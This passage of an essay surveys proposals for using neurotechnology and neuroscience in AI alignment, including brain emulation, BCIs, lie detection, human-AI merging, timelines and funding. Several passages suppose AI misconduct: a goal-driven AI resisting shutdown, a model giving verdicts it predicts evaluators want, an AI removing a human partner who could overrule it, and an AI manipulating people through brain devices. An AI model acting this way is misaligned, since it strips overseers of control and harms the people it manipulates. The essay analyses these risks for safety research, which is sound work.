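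Such comparisons have so far been poor at telling models apart. Mineault and colleagues plotted how well vision models matched brain data on nine datasets and found that the scores had barely changed in six years. They also describe a study in which people who spoke only English listened to podcasts. A model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain responses equally well. The two tasks are very different, so a good match with the brain is weak evidence that a model is doing what the brain does.

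Even a reliable match would need careful interpretation, because the person and the model might share a bias. A mismatch could be harmless if the model reached a sound verdict by a method people don't use. The comparison would be most useful for catching a model that gives an acceptable verdict only because it predicts that the evaluator will want it. But researchers could look for the model's representation of the evaluator instead, without using human brain data.

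### Copying the brain, whole or in part

Cvitkovic's design proposals start from the idea that the human brain "may be the closest thing we have to an optimizer" aligned with human values. The extreme case is whole-brain emulation, which he says would be aligned with at least one human's values by definition. This is true of a perfect copy at the moment of copying, but an emulated tyrant would also meet that definition. Mineault and colleagues add that a copy could behave unexpectedly if it got some physical details wrong or received different inputs, much as even identical twins can lead very different lives.

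A full emulation of a person is also far off. Researchers have mapped the wiring of an entire fruit fly brain and recorded up to a million neurons at once in mice. Mineault and colleagues thought that, within seven years, a coordinated effort could take on projects such as simulating a whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons.

Cvitkovic therefore also considers copying only part of human cognition. It might divide into sub-behaviors, in which case developers could build AI systems that perform only the safer ones. He gives the example of exploration and self-preservation, which different neural circuits might control. But leaving out the self-preservation circuit would not necessarily remove self-preservation. A system that has a goal and can plan has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. In animals, self-preservation also makes exploration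 more cautious, so a system that explored without it might be more dangerous.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which Cvitkovic commented on before publication, proposes research programs for partially copying the brain, including one on perception. Changing a photograph of a chihuahua in ways people can't see can make an image-recognition network confidently label it a microwave. Mineault and colleagues propose training networks to predict how neurons respond to images, studying what makes the brain's visual system so much harder to fool, and building that into AI.

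Another program fine-tunes AI models on brain data so that they learn something about how people reach an answer as well as the answer itself. When the roadmap appeared, this had improved some speech models, but fine-tuning on fMRI recordings of moral decisions had produced null results, possibly because there was too little data. The later studies of speech and language models described above advanced the method but did not test safety.

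Brain data also has to be compared with behavioral data, which is cheap to collect. Mineault and colleagues use an estimate that many kinds of behavior convey at most about 10 bits of information per second, while speech conveys about 39. In the experiments they surveyed, the best speech-decoding implant reached about 13 bits per second and fMRI about 7. The comparison is rough because the rates come from very different tasks, but it suggests that the quantity of information alone is unlikely to make brain data more useful than behavioral data.

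### Steven Byrnes and the brain's built-in drives

Byrnes has the most developed proposal for copying the brain's motivation. His theory divides the brain into a learning part, which he estimates makes up about 96% of the brain, and a mostly hardwired steering part, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to things a person learns about later. Evolution can't have built in a concept of "colleague", yet people feel ashamed in front of colleagues. According to the Asterisk article, Byrnes's answer is that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering part is about to do.

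Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. When someone tickles a baby, an innate circuit detects mild signs of danger without any serious threat, and the baby laughs. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning part and keeps the connections that help it predict the laughter. Years later, a joke activates some of the patterns the assessor relies on, so it predicts laughter and the steering part produces it, although the steering part has no concept of a joke. Byrnes thinks pride, shame and empathy become attached to learned concepts in a similar way.

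Some biological evidence supports this. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor, so the brain can generate rewards from a standard it has learned. But neither finding identifies the circuits behind human morality. The Asterisk article's writer, who is enthusiastic about the theory, admits that testing it without a more unified map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition".

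Byrnes wants researchers to work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in AI systems. This plan gives neurotechnology a clearer use than validating concepts does, though not the use Cvitkovic emphasizes. The relevant circuits lie deep in the brain, where wearable devices pick up little. Much of the work would probably involve wiring diagrams and invasive recordings in animals, including comparisons between related species with different social instincts.

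It would also matter mainly for AI systems built along these lines. Byrnes expects that large language models won't lead to general intelligence and that developers will converge on something more like the brain. If he is wrong, his theory is of little use to AI safety researchers, as the Asterisk article acknowledges. The misbehavior that Lindsey's team now investigates, including attacks on real computer systems, comes from language models, while Byrnes is preparing for a kind of AI that may not arrive.

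### Deciding what to leave out

People start wars, favor their own groups and fall for manipulation, so the human brain is an odd model of safety. Mineault and colleagues accept this and recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. The writer in The Transmitter agrees that nobody has to "import brains wholesale", and cites as a warning the chatbot Sydney, which learned from internet text that may have included a good deal of human hostility.

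Selecting only the good properties is reasonable, but they may share a mechanism with the bad ones. Mineault and colleagues want to emulate theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, because cooperation depends on it, but so does skilled lying. Developers would also need to copy whatever makes most people use this ability decently most of the time, which is much less well understood.

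Copying human motivation has the same problem. Water stops being rewarding once a person has drunk enough, and an AI system whose rewards faded like this would have less reason to pursue one goal without limit. But the reward from food never fades completely, and some researchers speculate that money acts through the same pathways. A faithful copy might therefore include a desire for ever more money.

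Human decency also depends on circumstances. Other people can resist, punish or outvote someone who behaves badly, and nobody can make thousands of copies of themselves. An AI system with ordinary human drives but far greater abilities might escape these limits, so evidence that the drives work well in people would not show that they are safe in the AI.

### The risk of faster AI progress

Knowledge of the brain could also make AI more capable before anyone has made it safe. Cvitkovic acknowledges this in *Cause Area*, noting that simple models of neurons helped inspire deep learning. He thinks neuroscience might speed up the development of aligned systems more than others, but writes that "it's not clear how one could be confident in advance" that it would. In the Protocol Labs talk, he mentioned the same risk but still thought the approach was well worth exploring. Participants in a January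 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and alignment were also uncertain. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that the work could be counterproductive if capabilities advanced faster than alignment. Keeping the technology confidential would reduce that risk, it adds, but make development more complex.

History only partly supports the worry that neuroscience will accelerate AI. DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games drew on ideas about how the brain replays memories and learns from reward. The architecture behind modern language models, however, owes little to the brain, and developers have improved it largely by adding data and computing power. If that continues, discoveries in neuroscience may not accelerate AI much. But developers who don't need neuroscience to build capable systems may also ignore safer brain-like designs, unless those designs perform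 just as well.

Byrnes's division suggests that researchers could reduce the risk by studying the steering part of the brain and leaving the learning part alone. Knowing how the cortex learns so efficiently could help developers build more powerful AI, while knowing where kindness comes from might mainly help them build safer AI. The separation isn't clean, because the steering part also rewards play and exploration, which help animals learn. The Asterisk article describes training signals as the least explored ingredient of modern AI, so a discovery about them could easily improve capabilities as well.

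The risk is smallest for the essay's proposal, because a better definition of lying, tested in people, would give AI developers few ideas for more powerful algorithms.

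## Human enhancement, development times and funding

Neurotechnology might also make AI safer by changing the people who build and govern it. According to Protocol Labs' write-up, Cvitkovic told the Lisbon audience that most, and arguably all, risks to humanity's survival arise partly because people act in ways they regret, fail to coordinate, or can't look past their narrow self-interest even when they disapprove of it in themselves. He hopes neurotechnology will help people behave as they already wish they did.

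### Better judgment

His examples are modest. Someone deciding whether to take a job offer might get a phone alert that their brain activity shows status quo bias, along with a note they wrote to themselves the last time it happened. In *Cause Area*, he also imagines devices that identify which memories a belief is based on, or that prevent an unwanted emotional reaction to new information.

A bias alert would have to tell bias from good judgment, since not changing course is sometimes the right decision. And a device that worked would help everyone who used it, including people building dangerous AI. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the pseudonymous writer niplav points out that safety researchers may not get these devices before other AI researchers do. Many people who build risky AI are already very intelligent but may lack wisdom, meaning the habit of asking whether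 they would endorse their work on reflection. If BCIs raised only intelligence, niplav would expect no net benefit. But niplav also considers that wisdom may not be a separate trait, in which case smarter people might understand the arguments about AI risk sooner.

Cvitkovic's emphasis on improving impulse control and reducing bias addresses this worry better than a plan to improve memory would. But better self-control might also help an engineer work longer hours on a dangerous system.

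### Lie detectors for AI agreements

Even if most developers build safe AI, one defector could cause a disaster. Cvitkovic therefore suggests using accurate lie detection to enforce agreements. Companies that control the hardware needed for advanced AI could sell only to customers whose brain scans showed they did not intend to build certain risky systems.

The detector would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 1,000 customers apply, 10 of them are lying, and the detector is right 95% of the time for both liars and honest customers. It would catch nine or ten of the liars, but it would also flag about 50 honest customers. The seller would need some other way to tell the liars from the honest customers who were flagged.

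A sincere promise can also fail, because the chief executive who made it might be replaced by someone who resells the chips. Lie detection shows at most what someone intends at the time of the test, so the seller would have to keep testing or inspect what the customer does with the hardware.

Cvitkovic also mentions stricter enforcement with devices that monitor or modify behavior. He admits that this may sound draconian but says it doesn't require coercion. But if people who refuse can't buy the chips they need to stay in business, few will feel free to say no. He does not want authoritarian governments to have perfect lie detectors, but it would be hard to develop one for chip sales and keep it from them.

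### Merging with AI

Developers could also build a hybrid, delegating an AI system's goal-setting or key decisions to circuits in a living human brain. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has cited merging humans with AI as a long-term goal. Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, quotes Musk's 2016 argument that if anyone who wanted to could merge with AI, nobody would have to worry about an evil AI dictator, "because we are the AI collectively".

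It is not clear what merging with AI would mean. Long finds the proposals vague and says they are unpopular among AI safety researchers, and niplav found no written explanation of how merging would work. In the more specific versions niplav reconstructs, a person connected through a BCI could rate possible outcomes for the AI system, take over one of its functions, such as long-term planning, or override its actions.

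Speed is a problem for each version. Suppose an AI system produces one plan per second and its human partner needs ten seconds to judge a plan. Either the system must wait or the person must approve most plans without reading them. A BCI that doubled the person's speed would cut the time to five seconds, but the advantage would disappear as soon as the AI became twice as fast. In niplav's view, merging is mostly faster interaction, which doesn't help much unless the interaction already makes the system safe.

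An AI system with goals of its own would also have a reason to get rid of a human partner who could overrule it. The hybrid would therefore be safest if the AI were already aligned, but people would then have the least need for the hybrid.

Cvitkovic accepts that the structure of a human-AI hybrid is unclear and that hybrids would probably lose to pure AI in the long run. He thinks they could still matter early on, if the outcome of a rapid rise in AI capabilities depends heavily on how it starts. This is possible, but working hybrids would have to arrive before AI systems outgrew their human partners. After weighing the arguments, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about 1.5 times more highly than before, but still preferred interpretability.

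### Devices that can change minds

Enhancement could also give an AI system new ways to manipulate people. Cvitkovic gives the example of a device that prevents impulsive behavior. An AI system that took control of such devices used by government officials could make the officials more inclined to take risks or seek revenge, which might escalate a conflict. According to niplav, people have long practice resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain has no comparable defense against signals sent directly to its neurons. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), which is hopeful about treating paralysis, warns that people could "forfeit sovereignty over the mind".

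People's values could shift even without an attack. Cvitkovic imagines a treatment that increases empathy and accidentally makes society too tolerant of antisocial behavior, and a device that raises people's earnings while slightly reducing their empathy. People would have a strong reason to keep using the device. They might also approve of their new values afterward, even if they would have rejected them beforehand.

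This is especially awkward for alignment, because human values are supposed to be the standard for AI. If a device makes people care less about privacy, an AI system that invades their privacy will be better aligned with them than before, even though the AI itself has not changed.

As a partial answer, Cvitkovic suggests using devices that sense brain activity but can't stimulate it. These would allow most of the uses that involve collecting data. Long similarly assumes that enhancement and merging require devices that write to the brain, while data for alignment requires only reading. Some enhancement would still be possible with sensing alone, since a phone can deliver a bias alert, but direct control over mood or impulses would not.

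Sensing alone still carries some risk. A malicious AI system could try several arguments on someone, use the brain data to see which one was changing their values, and refine it. Whoever controlled the bias alerts could also send false ones. Cvitkovic doubts that the first danger adds much risk, because an AI capable of it might not need neurotechnology to do catastrophic harm. That may be true of a vastly superior AI, but a less capable one could benefit a lot from the feedback.

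### What 16 specialists concluded

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to compare ways neurotechnology might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* groups their ideas into six routes:

- extracting human knowledge through BCIs
- enhancing people
- understanding how people form values
- "cyborgism", which combines human and AI thinking
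- whole-brain emulation
- using brain signals as rewards for AI

The participants split into groups to rank the routes. They expected the routes with the greatest impact on alignment to be the least feasible and take the longest. The exception was cyborgism, which they thought might be slow and difficult without having much impact even if it succeeded.

These rankings are rough. Participants chose which question to work on, and nobody chose the one about cost, so the organizers quickly ranked the routes by cost themselves. The workshop's main recommendation was to explore many routes cheaply before investing heavily in one. Participants also worried that the hardware would arrive after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

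### Thirty years, or ten to twenty

In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic estimates development times from how long earlier technologies took. In the late 1960s, surgeons first implanted prototype deep brain stimulators, which deliver current through electrodes inside the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped sales in 1976 until companies supplied trial data, and did not approve the treatment for all Parkinson's cases until 2002. He counts about 40 years from the first use in people to consistent use, including a regulatory pause of about 20 years.

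Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, took about 50 years to come into wide use. Surgeons first tried them in 1957, the FDA approved them for adults in 1984 and for children in 1990, and hundreds of thousands of people had received them by 2009. Adoption depended on demand as well as approval, since many deaf adults did not want the implants.

The Stentrode, which records from inside a blood vessel in the brain, has a shorter history. Its maker, Synchron, started in 2012 and published results in sheep in 2016. *Cause Area* dates the first human implant to 2022, but that must be too late, because Cvitkovic said in his talk that year that four Australians had already had the device for a little over a year. Moving from sheep to people therefore took about five years at most.

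Cvitkovic estimated a mean of 30 years, plus or minus 20, from first human demonstration to adoption, based on these and other cases, including laser eye surgery and mobile phones. The estimate is a judgment rather than a calculated average because "adoption" means different things in different cases.

His estimate for AI safety is shorter. The cases suggested that neurotechnologies take 10 to 20 years to go from preclinical work to a successful demonstration in people. Wide adoption wouldn't be necessary, because an alignment researcher might need only a few volunteers in a scanner. He concluded that "with concerted effort" tools could meaningfully benefit AI safety in 10 to 20 years, or between 2032 and 2042, counting from 2022. This is consistent with his talk, in which he expected nothing relevant within five years.

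The estimate assumes a concerted effort. If that effort began only now, in late 2026, the same reasoning would give 2036 to 2046. After a successful demonstration, researchers would still have to learn what the signals meant and find a way to use them in training or testing AI.

Some AI forecasts leave no time to develop neurotechnology. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The earliest date in Cvitkovic's range falls after those three years. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

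If Erdil's median forecast of 2040 is right, tools that arrived in 2032 would leave eight years to use them, while tools that arrived in 2042 would be two years late. So neurotechnology would help mainly if the slower forecasts are right. AI might speed up development by helping to design devices and decode signals, but it can't shorten every part of a trial, because researchers have to leave an implant in for two years to find out whether it still works after that long.

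### Implants and ultrasound in late 2026

Implants have advanced considerably since the talk. In March 2026, China made Neuracle's NEO the first invasive BCI approved for clinical use, according to *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026). In the United States, the FDA has allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants and that its implant remains investigational. In June, Synchron was preparing its own pivotal trial, according to *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (Tech Times, 2026).

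Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to talk with her grandchildren on a live phone call. Landymore (2026) reports in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* that Science Corporation can now sell a vision-restoring implant in Europe.

These devices restore lost abilities, and most record from or stimulate a small area. They are poorly suited to studying moral judgment, which involves many parts of the brain. Electrodes are also hard to scale up. By one estimate, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. Going from 10,000 neurons to the roughly 86 billion in a human brain would take about 23 doublings, or 170 years at that rate. Electrodes also destroy some of the cells around them, so researchers can't simply add more.

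Ultrasound is therefore more relevant to Cvitkovic's argument. It can detect changes in blood volume that follow neural activity, and he named it as a candidate for the 10-to-20-year estimate. He wrote that prototypes improved on fMRI tenfold in spatial resolution, temporal resolution and sensitivity.

Chengshan Zhang's 2026 review, *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, supports the spatial claim but not the temporal one. It gives a spatial resolution of about 100 micrometers, roughly ten times finer than the millimeter typical of fMRI. The scanner can produce an image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the effective temporal resolution is only one to two seconds because the blood responds slowly. A faster scanner would not improve it. The review also lists unresolved problems with decoding and with the safety of long-term exposure.

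The skull is another obstacle. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) acknowledges that the best results so far came from people or animals with part of the skull removed. In June, the company published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of blood vessels in a living human brain, made through an intact skull. This is progress, but the image shows the vessels rather than the brain's activity.

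### What slows development

Implants require surgery, which limits who will accept them. Regulation slows changes to an implant, since a company may need new approval and clinical data for each change. Recruiting volunteers is also hard. Until October, people who wanted to join Paradromics' study had to live within a four-hour drive of a clinical site. Paradromics says the FDA has now let it drop that rule. Recruitment could be even harder for alignment research, which would often need healthy people, who would gain no medical benefit.

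Patents matter more in neurotechnology than in AI software. Cvitkovic writes that large companies sometimes buy smaller competitors' patents and shelve them. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) shows how ownership can become separated from expertise. Neuralink owns the patent, which covers an interface made from transplanted neurons, but the inventors include Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, who left to found Science Corporation. The patent may give Neuralink the power to block others, though this doesn't mean it will.

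A former BCI researcher who replied to *Cause Area* on the EA Forum was much more pessimistic. The researcher had left the field after concluding that it was stuck, at least for non-medical uses. The skull and other tissue blur the brain's signals before they reach sensors outside the head. Scar tissue forms around implanted electrodes, so the device needs stronger signals, which cause more scarring. Drugs that suppress the immune system can help, but few healthy people would take them for a recreational implant.

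Cvitkovic replied that minimally invasive ultrasound, electrodes in blood vessels and light-sensitive cell therapies all get around these barriers, and that none of them existed 15 years earlier. He agreed that non-medical BCIs would spread slowly, but said they could still help AI safety.

His reply has held up fairly well for blood-vessel electrodes, which are now approaching a pivotal trial. It is less convincing for ultrasound, since it is still difficult to get a detailed picture of brain activity through an intact skull. Risk also remains a problem with only a few users, because an ethics board may hesitate to let even ten healthy people have brain surgery for AI research.

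### Spending and proposed grants

Cvitkovic estimated in 2022 that the world spent about $20 billion a year on neuroscience, and said he wouldn't be surprised if this was off by 25% in either direction. He estimated $4 billion, give or take 50%, for neurotechnology aimed at the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs.

The first figure is hard to reconstruct. The funders Cvitkovic lists, chiefly the US National Institutes of Health, account for roughly $6 billion to $12 billion, so the rest must come from others. He based the second on about $2 billion from governments and nonprofits, plus commercial investment. Commercial investment was about $850 million in a single quarter of 2021, according to one source whose quality he doubted.

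Almost none of this money had differential development as its stated goal. The only clear exception he found was Neuralink, which had raised $363 million, though he considered it debatable whether its goal of merging humans with AI would be beneficial. He proposed several cheaper projects:

| Proposal | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| Research and forecasting, including cost-effectiveness studies | Under $100,000 in the near term |
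| Open-source software and recruitment of trial volunteers | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars |
| A patent pool, through which owners would license patents together | Under $100,000 to start |
| Startups or focused research organizations (teams set up to build a particular tool) | Up to millions of dollars per project per year |

He also knew of three teams ready to start focused research organizations for tens of millions of dollars over about five years. A $30 million organization would cost $6 million a year, or 0.15% of his estimate of annual funding for non-drug neurotechnology. Although an AI safety funder could hardly change the field's total budget, it could pay for a tool that medical investors had no reason to fund.

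Some of the research Cvitkovic wanted has since taken place, including the 2023 workshop and the *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap. Much larger sums have gone to companies. Synchron raised $200 million, which will help pay for its pivotal trial. *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery. Bridge is closer to what Cvitkovic had in mind, since alignment researchers could use a good wearable scanner even if investors funded it for another purpose. But a company that needs customers may have little reason to test whether its scanner can detect a moral judgment, so a safety funder might do more good by funding that experiment than another device.
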